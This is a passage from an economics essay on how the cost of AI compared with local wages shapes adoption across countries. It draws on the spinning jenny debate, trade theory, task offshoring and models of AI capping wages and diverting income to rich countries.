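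The formula assumes that the reviewer and the worker earn the same wage. If a reviewer in the high-wage country earned $80 an hour, review would cost $16 a task and the cutoff would fall from 32 to 24. If a qualified reviewer in the low-wage country earned $20 an hour, five times the ordinary wage, review would cost $4 a task, as much as the worker, and AI would save nothing even if computing were free. A shortage of qualified reviewers can therefore delay adoption in a poor country more than its average wage would suggest.

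### Fixed costs and small firms

The cutoff leaves out the fixed cost of connecting AI to a firm's records, telephones and software. Firms in low-wage countries find this cost harder to recover because they save less on each task.

Suppose that integration costs $30,000, that the system lasts three years and that the firm needs a 10% annual return. For the task with *k* = 2, AI saves $30 at the high wage and $1.20 at the low wage, so the high-wage firm breaks even at about 400 tasks a year and the low-wage firm at about 10,000. Each task takes a person an hour, so this is about a fifth of one full-time job for the high-wage firm and five full-time jobs for the low-wage firm. The low-wage firm needs 25 times as much work even though its wage is only ten times lower, because the same $2 computing cost takes up a larger share of that wage.

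Cheaper programmers reduce this disadvantage but don't remove it. If the low-wage firm could get the integration done for $3,000, it would still have to automate about 1,000 tasks a year. Expensive credit increases the disadvantage. If the firm needed a 25% return on the original $30,000, it would have to automate about 12,800 tasks a year.

A fixed cost can also be written into the cutoff:

*k*\* = *γ*[(1 − *v*)*w* − *f*]/*p*,

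where *f* is the fixed cost per task. If *f* is $3.20, the high-wage cutoff falls by a tenth, from 32 to 28.8, and the low-wage cutoff falls to zero. A small firm in a poor country could then have no use for AI that needs integration, however little computing the task takes.

Firms can get round this by sharing the cost among many of them. If a vendor built one $30,000 booking system for 500 clinics, each clinic's share would be $60, plus the cost of connecting its own records. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, find that such sharing greatly increases the number of tasks worth automating. They also give it as a reason why early adopters tend to be large firms with standardised work.

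### Automating part of a task

So far the firm has had two options, a worker or an AI whose output someone reviews. Li and colleagues let the firm choose how much of the task to automate. Their starting point is that each gain in an AI's accuracy, whether from more data, more computing or a larger model, costs more than the last. Getting from good to nearly perfect accuracy can cost many times as much as getting to good.

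The firm keeps paying for accuracy until another dollar spent on it saves less than a dollar of labour. Where that happens depends on the wage, as in this made-up example of a task that takes a person an hour:

| Share of the task done by AI | Cost of the AI | Total cost at a $40 wage | Total cost at a $4 wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $40.00 | $4.00 |
| 50% | $1 | $21.00 | $3.00 |
| 80% | $4 | $12.00 | $4.80 |
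| 90% | $9 | $13.00 | $9.40 |
| 99% | $99 | $99.40 | $99.04 |

The high-wage firm does best with AI handling 80% of the task and the low-wage firm with 50%, and neither would choose 99%. If the only choice were between 80% and nothing, the low-wage firm would not use AI. AI can therefore become cheaper than local workers for some parts of a task before others. A receptionist in Manila might hand over simple bookings years before AI becomes cheaper for the difficult ones.

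Li and colleagues estimated how common each outcome would be in the United States. They chose computer vision, software that interprets images, because research such as a 2024 study by Svanberg and colleagues had produced plenty of data on how its performance improves with scale. They identified 420 visual tasks in 263 occupations and used a survey of 3,778 workers and experts to find out how accurately each task has to be done. Then they compared the cost of reaching different levels of accuracy with the wages saved.

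For firms acting alone, automation was worthwhile for only about 11% of the pay that goes to these tasks, and most of the saving came from partial automation. When many firms shared one system, the figure rose sharply, and firms that adopted it usually automated most of the task. So partial automation is partly a result of small scale. Li and colleagues expect it to last in many kinds of work, but judging by their results, it will probably shrink wherever vendors can sell the same system to a whole industry.

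The 11% applies to one kind of AI at American wages. General-purpose language models often do a task reasonably well without extra training, so a firm can start partway down the table at little cost. A small firm in a poor country may be able to afford only the accuracy that comes without extra training.

### Why a step's neighbours matter

Setting a cutoff for each task also assumes that tasks are separate, but in much office work each step uses the result of the one before. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) study "chains", in which AI does several consecutive steps and a person checks only the final result. Their example is a data scientist who defines a question, finds data, analyses it, drafts a report and presents the findings. AI could do the middle three steps in one go, leaving the data scientist to check the report.

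A person needs to check a chain of AI steps only once, however long it is, so it can make sense to give AI a step that a person does better. Suppose AI does steps A and C reliably but gets step B, which comes between them, right only two times in three. A person can do B in ten minutes, and checking any AI output also takes ten minutes. If B were the only step, a person should do it, because AI would need one and a half attempts on average, which would take 15 minutes to check.

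But if a person does B, someone also has to check A's output beforehand and C's output at the end, which brings the total to 30 minutes. If AI does all three steps, a person checks only the end result, one and a half times on average. That takes 15 minutes, so the firm gives B to AI as well.

In the short run, firms in Demirer and colleagues' model minimise workers' time and do not pay for computing. If computing has a price, the local wage matters again. Saving 15 minutes is worth $10 at an hourly wage of $40 and $1 at an hourly wage of $4. To save that time, a firm has to run all three steps one and a half times, which takes 4.5 AI steps instead of two. At 50 cents a step, the extra 2.5 steps cost $1.25, so only the high-wage firm would pay for them.

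Demirer and colleagues looked for chains in data on what people use Anthropic's Claude for. They took the order of steps from business processes that practitioners had documented, and used a language model to order the tasks of other occupations. Steps done by AI were next to each other more often than expected by chance. When similar steps occurred in different workflows, AI was more likely to do a step if it also did the neighbouring ones. Among workflows with the same share of steps suited to AI, those with the steps scattered used AI less than those with the steps clustered together. These correlations could have causes other than chaining, but all three fit the theory.

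Chaining also makes adoption less smooth. Small improvements in AI may change nothing for a while, until one makes a longer chain reliable enough for the firm to automate several steps at once. A country with many jobs that AI could partly do can still see little automation if something keeps interrupting the chain, such as a paper form that a clerk has to copy into a computer.

### The spinning jenny as a test

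AI is too new to show how wages affect adoption over decades, so economic history offers a longer test. Before the 1760s, a spinner in Britain, France or India made cotton yarn one thread at a time on a wheel. James Hargreaves, a weaver in Lancashire, then invented the spinning jenny, which let one person turn many spindles at once. By 1788 Britain reportedly had 20,070 jennies. The French government obtained one in 1771 and promoted it, but France had only about 900 in 1790, almost all in state-supported factories. There is no record that anyone in India considered using it.

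Allen (2007), in *The Industrial Revolution in Miniature*, attributes the difference to wages. He calculated the annual return to a woman who bought a jenny with 24 spindles for use at home. The return is the interest rate *r* at which the purchase price equals the discounted savings over the machine's life:

*J* = sum over years 1 to *n* of (*w* × Δ*L* − *m*) / (1 + *r*)^*t*

Here *J* is the price of the jenny, *w* the spinner's daily wage, Δ*L* the days of labour saved each year, *m* the yearly maintenance cost, *n* the machine's life and *t* the year. In the central case, the spinner had worked the equivalent of 100 full days a year before the jenny tripled her output per hour. She could then make the same yarn in 33 days, saving 67.

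In England a jenny cost 840 pence and a spinner earned 6.25 pence a day. The jenny saved 417 pence a year, or 333 after maintenance, which is an annual return of 38% over ten years. In France the jenny cost 2,800 sous and the daily wage was 9 sous, so the return was only 2.5%. Other investments at the time returned about 15%, so the jenny was well worth buying in England but not in France. For India, Allen obtained −5.2%, but he had to estimate both the price of a jenny and women's wages. Some other inputs are also rough, such as the maintenance cost, which comes from a hand-operated spinning machine that India promoted in the 1950s.

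Allen (2013), in *The High Wage Economy and the Industrial Revolution*, estimates that rising pay for spinners would also have raised a jenny's annual return within England, from less than 3% before 1700 to 20% in 1700 and about 33% by the middle of the century. After machines spread, hand spinners' pay fell to 5 pence a day by 1795, and the higher wages that Zeira's model predicts for the remaining tasks went to other people.

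### The dispute over Allen's figures

Allen's result depends on the odd assumption that a spinner buys an expensive machine, uses it for 33 days a year and then leaves it idle. Gragnolati, Moschella and Pugliese (2011) point this out in *The Spinning Jenny and the Industrial Revolution*. They repeated the calculation with Allen's data, but let the spinner keep working 100 days a year and sell three times as much yarn.

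| Country | Same output, fewer days (Allen) | Same days, more output (Gragnolati and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| England | 38% | 138.8% |
| France | 2.5% | 53.5% |
| India | −5.2% | Not calculated |

On these figures the jenny was a good investment in both countries, so Gragnolati and colleagues conclude that wages and machine prices cannot explain why the French did not buy it.

In his reply, *The Spinning Jenny* (2011), Allen accepted that the return would be higher in both countries if spinners made more yarn, but noted that it would still be much higher in England. He defended his assumption by arguing that spinners probably aimed for a certain level of consumption and worked only as much as that required. Humphries and Schneider, in *Losing the Thread*, find this hard to reconcile with evidence that many spinners were poor, had few other ways to earn money and valued the work. The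 economic history blogger Pseudoerasmus (2016), in *Random thoughts on critiques of Allen’s theory of the Industrial Revolution*, adds that Allen's argument conflicts with research suggesting that households in this period worked more to buy new goods.

The critics have the stronger argument, but their calculation assumes that each spinner could sell three times as much yarn without lowering the price. The truth is probably between the two cases, and the French result changes quickly between them. On Allen's figures, a French spinner needed to use the jenny for only about 47 days a year to earn a 15% return, making 40% more yarn than before, while an English spinner needed about 20 days. France's lower wages and more expensive jennies together more than doubled the work needed to justify a purchase, but they did not rule it out. In a follow-up, Gragnolati, Moschella and Pugliese themselves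 argue that the machines were profitable only where sales grew enough to cover the purchase price, and that for some time this was true only in England.

Historians also disagree about the wages. Humphries and Schneider collected records of spinners' earnings and found much lower pay than Allen had assumed. Pseudoerasmus summarises their earlier estimate as about 4 pence a day, against more than 8 in Allen's account. At 4 pence, the central English return would drop from 38% to about 17%, barely enough to justify the purchase. Allen (2018), in *Spinning their Wheels*, replies that most of these women worked part-time, so their daily earnings understate the wage for a full day. If he is right, using the lower figure would count part-time work twice, because his calculation already allows for it. The dispute is hard to settle because the records rarely give hours.

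Another objection is that higher wages do not raise unit labour cost if workers are proportionately more productive. Pseudoerasmus cites Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda, who make this argument about English workers. Merchants paid spinners by the pound of yarn, as Humphries and Schneider note, so a pound cost a merchant the same whether it took one day or two to spin. Productivity also affects the choice between workers and AI. If the $4 worker in the earlier example needed two hours for a task, and twice as long to review the AI's output, the cutoff would be 6.4 instead of 3.2.

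### Buying a jenny and renting an AI

The wage was only part of the difference between England and France, and the price of the machine mattered more. At the exchange rate Allen uses, a French spinner earned 28% less than an English one, but a jenny cost two-thirds more in France. It therefore cost 134 days' pay in England and 311 in France. If the French could have bought jennies at the English price, Allen's method would give them a return of about 22%, well above the 15% they could earn elsewhere. If they had earned English wages but paid the French price, the return would have been about 15%.

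By contrast, customers in most countries pay roughly the same price for AI, which removes the larger of the two obstacles French spinners faced. But the wage gap, which was the smaller obstacle, is now far wider. English spinners earned about 1.4 times as much as French ones, whereas average American pay is 68 times average Rwandan pay.

A firm that uses AI also pays for each task instead of buying the machine. The provider owns the data centre, so the firm spends little in a month when it has little work. Allen and his critics argued about how many days a year the jenny stood idle, but idle days hardly matter to a firm that rents. Local interest rates matter less too, because the firm does not have to borrow to buy a machine and then wait years for the savings to recover its price.

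The jenny's successors eventually spread to countries with lower wages. According to Allen, the mule, a later machine that combined the jenny with rollers, was profitable in many places by 1850. Falling computing prices could spread AI much faster, but they do not reduce the cost of connecting it to a firm's own systems, which is the part of AI that most resembles buying a jenny. Even if computing became free, the low-wage firm that paid $30,000 for integration would need about 3,800 tasks a year to recover the money, the work of nearly two full-time employees.

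## Trade theory when AI work has one world price

A firm that finds AI too expensive to use can still lose business to it, because its foreign customers can buy AI themselves. Trade theory helps explain how far this competition can push wages down. Economists have long used it to study why countries with very different wages trade with each other and whether trade makes those wages more equal.

### Comparative advantage

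A country can export something that foreigners are better at producing. Suppose a worker in a rich country can process 40 insurance claims or make 20 tyres in a day, while a worker in a poor country can process 20 claims or make four tyres. The rich country's worker is better at both, but gives up half a tyre for each claim processed, while the poor country's worker gives up only a fifth of a tyre. The poor country therefore has a comparative advantage in processing claims, and the rich country has one in making tyres.

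Golub and Hsieh (2000) express the same idea through relative unit labour costs, which depend on productivity, wages and the exchange rate. If the daily wage is $120 in the rich country and $40 in the poor one, the costs are:

| | Rich country | Poor country |
|---|---|---|
| Labour cost of a claim | $3 | $2 |
| Labour cost of a tyre | $6 | $10 |

Both countries gain if each sells what it makes more cheaply than the other. A day spent making tyres in the rich country buys 60 claims, instead of the 40 it could process itself. A day spent on claims in the poor country buys almost seven tyres, instead of the four it could make itself. Both gain as long as the rich country's wage is between two and five times the poor country's. Outside that range, one country would be cheaper at both. So comparative advantage gives a less productive country something to export, but its workers earn a lower wage.

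Now suppose that AI can process claims for $1 each. Nobody will pay a worker in the poor country more than $20 for a day's claims. If tyres still sell for $6, the worker can earn $24 by making four of them, so workers switch to tyres and their pay falls from $40 to $24. The rich country's wage is now five times theirs, up from three times. A day's pay buys four tyres, as many as a worker could have made in a day without trade. It also buys the processing of 24 claims, more than before, but few households in a poor country spend much on claims processing.

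### How free trade could equalize wages

In the example, wages differ because productivity differs. The Heckscher–Ohlin model instead assumes that every country has the same technology and that countries differ only in how much labour, capital and other factors of production they have. Under strict conditions, free trade in goods then equalizes wages and returns to capital across countries, even if nobody migrates. Economists call this result factor price equalization.

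Economists once believed that trade would only partly equalize wages between countries. Samuelson (1948) recalls teaching this until a student challenged it, then finding no adequate proof in Ohlin's treatise. Samuelson (1949), in *International Factor-Price Equalisation Once Again*, lists the conditions under which trade equalizes wages fully.

A small example shows why it happens. Suppose a shirt takes two hours of labour and one hour of machine time, and a bag of fertiliser takes one hour of labour and three of machine time. Free trade gives each good the same price everywhere, say $8 for a shirt and $14 for fertiliser. Competition removes profits, so each price equals the cost of production:

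2*w* + *r* = 8

*w* + 3*r* = 14

Here *w* is the hourly wage and *r* is the hourly cost of a machine. The only solution is *w* = $2 and *r* = $4, so every country that makes both goods must pay those amounts. If such a country has many workers and few machines, it makes more shirts and exports them rather than paying lower wages. Trefler (1998), in *Immigrants and Natives in General Equilibrium Trade Models*, proves the same result for firms that can vary their mix of inputs.

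The result is fragile, as the example shows when one condition at a time fails:

| Change to the example | Hourly wage | Hourly cost of a machine |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2.00 | $4.00 |
| Workers take twice as long over everything | $1.00 | $4.00 |
| Shipping leaves shirt makers $7 a shirt | $1.40 | $4.20 |
| The country makes only shirts | $2.00 or less | $4.00 or more |

Shipping reduces the shirt makers' price by an eighth but the wage by almost a third, because shirts need a lot of labour. If a country makes only shirts, their price gives one equation for two unknowns, the wage and the rental rate of machines, so the wage also depends on how many workers and machines the country has. The same problem arises when there are more factors than goods. If skilled workers were a third factor, two prices could not determine three rates of pay.

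### Why wages have stayed unequal

Trefler gives the example of Samsung, which in the 1990s moved picture tube production from New Jersey, where it paid $9 an hour, to Tijuana, Mexico, where it paid $1.10. Wage gaps between countries can be even wider. Fisher and Marshall (2014) note in *Testing the Heckscher-Ohlin-Vanek Paradigm in a World with Cheap Foreign Labor* that, in data Trefler used for earlier work, wages in Bangladesh were 5% of those in the United States.

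Differences in productivity explain part of the gap. In the table, workers who take twice as long earn half as much, although the price of machines is the same, so wages are equal per unit of productivity. Trefler (1993), in *International Factor Price Differences*, tested this version of the theorem. He calculated how productive each country's workers would have to be for the Heckscher–Ohlin model to predict trade correctly, and found that these productivity levels closely matched actual wages. The test covered 33 countries in 1983, according to *International productivity and factor price comparisons*.

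Fisher and Marshall argue that such a simple correction is not enough. If American workers differed from Chinese ones only in being twice as productive, each American industry would need half as many workers and pay each of them twice as much, so labour would make up the same share of its costs in both countries. But in food production, labour's share was 39% in the United States and 78% in China. Their earlier test in *Leontief Was Not Right After All* (2010) also strongly rejected Trefler's correction.

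Morrow and Trefler (2017), in *Endowments, Skill-Biased Technology, and Factor Prices*, used data from 38 countries and found that both explanations matter. Workers in poorer countries are less productive, but pay differs even after allowing for productivity. One reason may be that rich and poor countries make different goods, like the country in the table that makes only shirts. Labour is cheaper for a foreign employer only to the extent that the wage gap exceeds the productivity gap.

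### The ceiling that AI puts on pay

An AI service is more like a worker than a shirt, except that employers everywhere can hire it at about the same price. Let *c* be the cost of having AI do what a typical worker does in an hour, including review. If a particular worker does *q* times as much in an hour, an employer could buy the same output from AI for *c* × *q*. The employer therefore has no reason to pay more than that for the worker:

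hourly labour cost ≤ *c* × *q*

If AI costs $20 to do what a typical worker does in an hour, an employer will pay up to $10 an hour for someone who does half as much, and up to $30 for someone who does one and a half times as much. These limits apply to the employer's whole labour cost, so the worker's wage has to be lower.

Dividing both sides by *q* shows that labour cost per unit of output cannot exceed *c* in any country. Workers at this limit in two countries cost the same per unit of output, even if the countries make different goods and never trade with each other. *The Theorems of International Trade with Factor Mobility* helps to explain how AI could equalise these costs when trade in goods has not. The basic theorems hold if there are at least as many international markets as factors, counting markets for both goods and factors. AI that could replace labour perfectly would add an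 international market without adding a new factor.

However, AI only pushes wages down, whereas trade in Samuelson's theorem also raises low wages. An AI service that costs $20 limits the pay of someone who earns $40 for the same work, but it does not raise the pay of someone who earns $3.

The ceiling also applies only to tasks that AI can do. A hairdresser in Chicago can keep earning many times as much as one in Manila, because AI cannot cut hair and few customers will fly abroad for a haircut. Two countries could therefore have the same pay for processing a claim but very different pay for cutting hair, and their average wages could stay far apart.

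In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, Jackson and Kanik (2026) find a similar split in a model of a single economy. Workers whom AI can replace, such as customer service staff and routine coders, earn less as AI gets better, because the price of AI determines their wage. The wages of doctors, teachers and others whom AI does not replace rise in line with GDP, and the wages of people needed to build AI rise faster.

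The model also implies that pay in work exposed to AI does not recover when some workers leave, because AI can supply whatever they stop producing. If half of a city's call centre workers found other jobs, the rest would have no more bargaining power than before.

Displaced workers can still affect wages elsewhere when they look for new jobs. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) models a developing country in which cheaper AI pushes people out of formal export firms and into informal local work. Demand for local goods grows enough in the model to raise their price, and the average real wage rises, even though more people competing for informal work would normally reduce its pay. Wages would have less protection in a country whose residents spent more of the gains on imports.

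### Which work crosses first

The ceiling reaches different groups of workers at different AI prices. Suppose a task that takes a person an hour has a unit labour cost of $40 in a rich country. In a poor country, it costs $10 when export workers do it for foreign customers and $3 when other workers do it for local ones. Export workers may cost more because they need a foreign language or more schooling. The table shows who does the work as the price of AI falls.

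| Cost of AI | Local work in the rich country | Work exported by the poor country | Local work in the poor country |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | Workers | Workers | Workers |
| $20 | AI | Workers | Workers |
| $8 | AI | AI | Workers |
| $2 | AI | AI | AI |

When AI costs $20, a clinic in the rich country saves money by using it instead of a receptionist, but an insurer there still pays less by sending claims to the poor country. At $8, the insurer also switches to AI. The poor country then loses that export income, while its own firms can hire someone for $3 and have no reason to buy AI until it costs less than that.

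The length of this period depends on how quickly AI gets cheaper. If the price fell 13-fold each year, as Roodman and Bye estimate, it would drop from $10 to $3 in less than six months. If it halved each year, as Zhu estimates, that would take about 21 months. If it stopped falling at $8, the poor country would lose the exports without its firms ever saving money by using AI.

### Trade costs and trade in tasks

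If the export workers cost only $10, it may seem odd that the rich country has any workers doing similar tasks for $40. Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg (2006), in *Trading Tasks*, explain this with a model in which firms send abroad individual tasks instead of whole products. Each task takes more labour when people do it at a distance, and some tasks are much harder to send abroad than others. Firms start with the easiest and continue until, for the last one,

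*w* = *βt*(*I*) × *w*\*

The home wage is *w* and the foreign wage is *w*\*. *βt*(*I*) is the labour that task *I* takes abroad, as a multiple of what it takes at home. Better communications reduce *β* for all tasks. If the wage is $40 at home and $10 abroad, firms send a task abroad if it takes less than four times as much labour there.

These extra costs mean that exported work does not all cross at $10. The multiples below are invented:

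| Task | Labour needed abroad, as a multiple | Full cost of doing it abroad | AI becomes the cheapest option below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data entry | 1.2 | $12 | $12 |
| Technical support | 2 | $20 | $20 |
| Managing a project | 3.5 | $35 | $35 |
| Reception desk | 5 | $50 | $40 |

The poor country can therefore start losing exports when AI costs $35, long before it costs $10. But it won't lose them until AI is cheaper than local workers in the rich country, because firms there would not have sent a task abroad if that cost more than the $40 they pay locally. Trade costs narrow the gap between the price at which AI undercuts the rich country's workers and the price at which it replaces the poor country's exports, but they don't reverse the order.

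The table also uses the same AI cost for every task. Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg cite research suggesting that routine tasks are easier to send abroad, because their rules are easy to explain and managers can check that workers followed them. AI may also need less review on such tasks. If AI did data entry at a third of the cost of project management, the poor country would lose both tasks at about the same time.

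Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg also show that sending tasks abroad can raise the wages of people at home who do similar work. When sending tasks abroad gets cheaper, firms save money on every task they have already moved. The industries that rely most on this labour save the most, so they expand, hire more people for the tasks that remain and bid up wages. But lower prices for goods that use a lot of low-skilled labour can push wages down, and so can competition for jobs from workers whose tasks have moved abroad.

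In the simplest version of the model, which covers a small country with fixed prices, only the gain to workers at home remains. If firms had already moved a fifth of low-skilled tasks abroad, and the average task moved took three-quarters as much labour as the hardest one moved, a 10% fall in the cost of offshoring would raise low-skilled wages by about 1.9%. If firms had moved no tasks, the same fall would not change wages.

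Cheaper AI could help workers in rich countries in the same way, as long as enough tasks remain that AI cannot do cheaply. The calculation treats the foreign wage as fixed, so it leaves out the people abroad who used to do the work.

### Quality differences

A mistake may cost a foreign bank far more than a local shop. Suppose the errors in an hour's worth of AI work cost the bank $8 more than a person's errors would, and cost the shop 50 cents more. The bank would switch to AI when that hour's worth of work cost $2, and the shop would switch at $2.50. Firms in the poor country would then adopt AI before the country's exporters lost any work to it. Poor performance in the local language has the opposite effect, because it delays local use but not the loss of exports.

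Low local productivity can also reverse the order in which AI becomes cheaper than different groups of workers. If local workers earn $3 an hour but take four times as long as export workers to do the same work, their unit labour cost is $12, compared with $10 for the export workers. As the price of AI falls, it becomes cheaper than the local workers first.

Trefler distinguishes low productivity due to the worker, such as from a poor education, from low productivity due to the country. AI could avoid the first kind but might share the second. For example, a clinic that keeps its records on paper slows down an AI as well as a receptionist.

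### Low-wage staff who use AI

So far the choice has been between export workers and AI, but export firms can use AI too. Suppose a person has to spend 12 minutes checking AI output that would have taken an hour to produce by hand. The total cost then depends on where the reviewer works:

| Method | Cost if running the AI costs $6 | Cost if running it costs $2 |
|---|---|---|
| Export workers without AI | $10 | $10 |
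| Export workers who review AI | $8 | $4 |
| Rich-country staff who review AI | $14 | $10 |

Export workers who use AI are the cheapest option at both prices. Their customers would save nothing by bringing the work home and using the same AI, because reviewers at home earn four times as much.

This also changes the order of the crossings. If exporters never adopted AI, customers who had their own staff review its work would switch to AI only when the running cost fell below $2. Local firms in the poor country, whose reviewers earn $3 an hour, would switch at $2.40, so AI would replace exported work last. The original order is more likely when AI needs little review or when customers can also hire reviewers in a low-wage country.

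Export firms can keep their customers and still need far fewer people. In the example, a task that took an hour of work now takes 12 minutes, so sales would have to grow fivefold to employ as many people as before. At a running cost of $6, the price falls by only a fifth, to $8, which is unlikely to bring in that many new customers. Only $2 of that $8 goes to local workers. *Burning the Bridge* finds in its model that exporters who use AI keep a smaller share of their revenue in the country but can produce more.

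Reviewers could in principle earn more than export workers do now. A customer who would have to spend $14 to do the work at home might pay up to $8 for the 12 minutes of review, or $40 an hour. But competition from reviewers in other low-wage countries would probably keep pay well below that.

The advantage of cheap reviewers also shrinks as AI gets more reliable. It is worth $6 when review takes 12 minutes, but only 60 cents when review takes just over a minute. Managing a foreign supplier could easily cost more than that, and customers would then do better to run the AI themselves.

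### Wages when AI can do all work

The ceiling applies to almost everyone if AI can do every kind of work. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) models an economy with artificial general intelligence, which he defines as the ability to do all economically valuable work with enough computing power, or compute. He also assumes that compute keeps growing without limit.

Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, has to expand for the economy to keep growing. Supplementary work, possibly including hospitality and the arts, does not. AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, though people may work alongside it, while some supplementary work stays entirely with people. In the long run, people who do the same work as AI earn

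wage = value of a unit of compute × compute needed to replace the worker

If replacing an hour of someone's work takes 10 units of compute and each unit is worth $2, that person earns $20 an hour. People in supplementary work earn less than it would cost to replace them with compute, since otherwise firms would automate their jobs too.

In Restrepo's model, wages therefore stay above zero but stop growing with the economy. More compute means more output, while the value of human work has a fixed limit, so labour's share of income falls towards zero. He cites other researchers' estimates that the world's computers can perform 10²¹ operations a second and could eventually perform 10⁵⁴. A human brain performs an estimated 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. On those figures, all human brains together have thousands of times the capacity of all computers, although AI may need much less computing than a brain to do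 the same job.

Restrepo argues that workers as a group still earn more in total than they did before AI, because some of them could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. In a competitive economy, they would already have moved there if it paid them more. He notes that the argument may fail if land or another scarce resource limits production, because the zone would have to compete with AI for it.

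The argument is also weaker for a single country. In the tyre example, the poor country could ban AI and process claims as before, but it could not make foreigners pay the old price for that work. It can guarantee itself only the income it would have without trade, which is lower than what it earned by exporting claims processing. Wages can therefore rise for the world as a whole while falling in a country that used to export work AI now does.

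The speed of the change depends on what limits AI. If AI can already do the work but there is not enough compute, Restrepo finds that wages adjust gradually as more becomes available. If compute is plentiful but the necessary algorithm is missing, pay can drop suddenly when someone finds it. An outsourcing industry that depends on a single skill would then have little warning.

### Whether scarce compute protects workers

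Some economists and commentators argue that people could keep their jobs even if AI became better at everything, as long as there was too little compute to meet demand. Noah Smith presents this as possible but not certain in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a 2024 essay he reposted in 2026. In his example, a human doctor produces $200 of value in an hour's appointment. A certain amount of compute could produce $1,000 of value doing the same work, or $2,000 as an electrical engineer. Using the compute as a doctor would produce $1,000 less than using it as an engineer, so the human doctor still sees the patient.

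*Five misunderstandings about AI's labor impacts* compares this to poor countries, which can still sell things to rich countries that are more efficient at everything. Econlib, an economics website, compares it to a master weaver who leaves winding bobbins to a slower apprentice because the master's time is worth more at the loom.

Smith's example also shows what happens to pay if compute becomes less scarce. The human appointment is worth a fifth as much as the AI's, so once AI doctors are available, patients will pay at most a fifth as much for it:

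| What the compute can earn elsewhere | Who sees patients | The most a human doctor can charge |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | People | $200 |
| $800 | AI, and people who accept lower pay | $160 |
| $100 | AI, and people who accept lower pay | $20 |

The doctor can have a comparative advantage in every row, but in the last one she has to work for a tenth of what she used to earn. *Why I'm worried about job loss* raises the general objection that people can keep a comparative advantage in a few tasks while wages collapse and most of the gains go to the owners of capital.

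Smith replies that compute will not become cheap in this sense, however abundant it is, because AI makes society richer, richer people want more of what AI produces, and the best alternative use of compute therefore keeps getting more valuable. In Restrepo's model, the value of compute instead falls as supply grows, then settles at a level above zero. If AI specialised in a few tasks and left the rest to people, the economy would keep producing more of some things but no more of others. The economy does better when AI is used in every bottleneck task, including those people already do.

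Restrepo's reasoning is stronger if AI can do everything, because extra compute will then go wherever output is falling behind. Smith's is more convincing while important tasks remain beyond AI or chips are hard to produce. But the ceiling on pay for a task depends on how much compute the task needs as well as on the price of compute. If compute doubled in price but the task needed only a tenth as much, the ceiling would fall by 80%.

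Smith also accepts that his argument depends on a shortage that affects AI but not people. A shortage of energy or land would affect both, because people need them too. Horses still had a comparative advantage in pulling things after cars appeared, but the land and labour needed to keep them became more valuable in other uses. Smith thinks governments might have to limit how much energy and land data centres can use.

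Scarce compute would help workers in low-wage countries most. If demand from rich countries kept the cost of AI at $20 in the central example, export workers who cost $10 would keep both their jobs and their pay, while workers in the rich country would have to accept half their previous pay. If AI's cost fell to $8, the export workers could keep their jobs only by accepting lower pay, which a minimum wage of $9 would prevent. If it fell to $2, they would have to look for work that AI could not do.

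## Models of countries that buy AI work from abroad

AI can push down some people's wages and still make their country richer, because the firms that use it save money. If a foreign company supplies the AI, though, part of what firms used to pay local workers leaves the country. Economists study the overall effect with general-equilibrium models, which calculate changes in wages, prices, trade and investment together. The models' results differ on whether poorer countries gain or lose income, mostly because of different assumptions about displaced workers, export prices and the price of AI.

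### Investment that moves to rich countries

Alonso, Berg and colleagues (2022), in *Will the AI revolution cause a great divergence?*, model a rich country and a poor one that both produce with labour, ordinary capital and "robots", a term that covers AI as well as machines. The rich country is more productive and pays higher wages, so its firms use more robots per worker:

robots per worker in the rich country ÷ robots per worker in the poor country = (rich wage ÷ poor wage)^*σ*

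The elasticity of substitution, *σ* (sigma), measures how readily firms replace workers with robots when wages rise. If wages are ten times higher in the rich country than in the poor one and *σ* is 1, the rich country uses ten times as many robots per worker, and robots account for the same share of income in both countries. If *σ* is 3, the rich country uses a thousand times as many robots per worker, and they account for a much larger share of its income.

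Better robots therefore help the rich country more. In a working-paper version, Alonso, Berg and colleagues (2020) started from a 15-fold gap in income per person, with 4% of the rich country's income coming from robots. They then doubled the productivity of robots in both countries. Income eventually rose in both, but it rose more in the rich country when *σ* was above 1.

The poor country could also become poorer for a while. Firms in the rich country want to invest more, so savers in the poor country lend them money. When *σ* was 3, the poor country's stock of ordinary capital shrank for a long time, its GDP fell at first, and its wages fell further than the rich country's before recovering. Interest on the loans let the poor country consume more than it produced in the long run. Stopping capital from leaving would prevent most of the early losses, but also almost all of the long-run gain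 in consumption. The model has only one household in each country, so it doesn't separate people with savings, who would receive the interest in practice, from people without.

The evidence for a high *σ* is suggestive. Across 43 countries in 2010, a 1% higher manufacturing wage was associated with about 1.65% more industrial robots per worker. But high-wage countries differ in other ways, and AI may not spread as industrial robots did. Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, also expect AI to raise growth less in low-income countries than in rich ones, even if poor countries become better prepared for AI and get better access to it.

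### Falling prices for exports

A country can also lose from AI that it doesn't use. In *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) argue that AI could reverse the gains developing countries have made from joining the world economy. They expect AI to reduce the need for labour and natural resources, which many of these countries export directly or in their products, and to create winner-takes-all markets that favour rich countries.

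The loss comes through the terms of trade, the price of a country's exports relative to its imports. Suppose a country sells $100 of clothing abroad and spends the money on machinery. If automation elsewhere lowers the price of clothing by 20%, the same exports buy only $80 of machinery. The country is poorer even though its factories produce as much as before.

Alonso and colleagues find that this can cause a permanent loss when they add a second product to their model and divide workers into skilled and unskilled. The poor country specialises in the product that needs more unskilled labour. Robots replace mainly unskilled workers, so the price of that product falls. Better robots also raise the country's output, but only slightly because it uses few of them, so the loss from the lower price can outweigh the gain.

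This assumption about skills suits factory robots better than language models. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* reviews studies in which educated workers in Latin America are more exposed to AI than other workers there. If AI is also more likely to replace them, countries that sell office services may be at greatest risk from falling export prices.

### Replacing $100 of wages with $60 of AI

In Alonso and colleagues' model, people in any country can invest in robots and earn the return. In later models, firms buy AI as a service from a foreign company, which receives the money instead.

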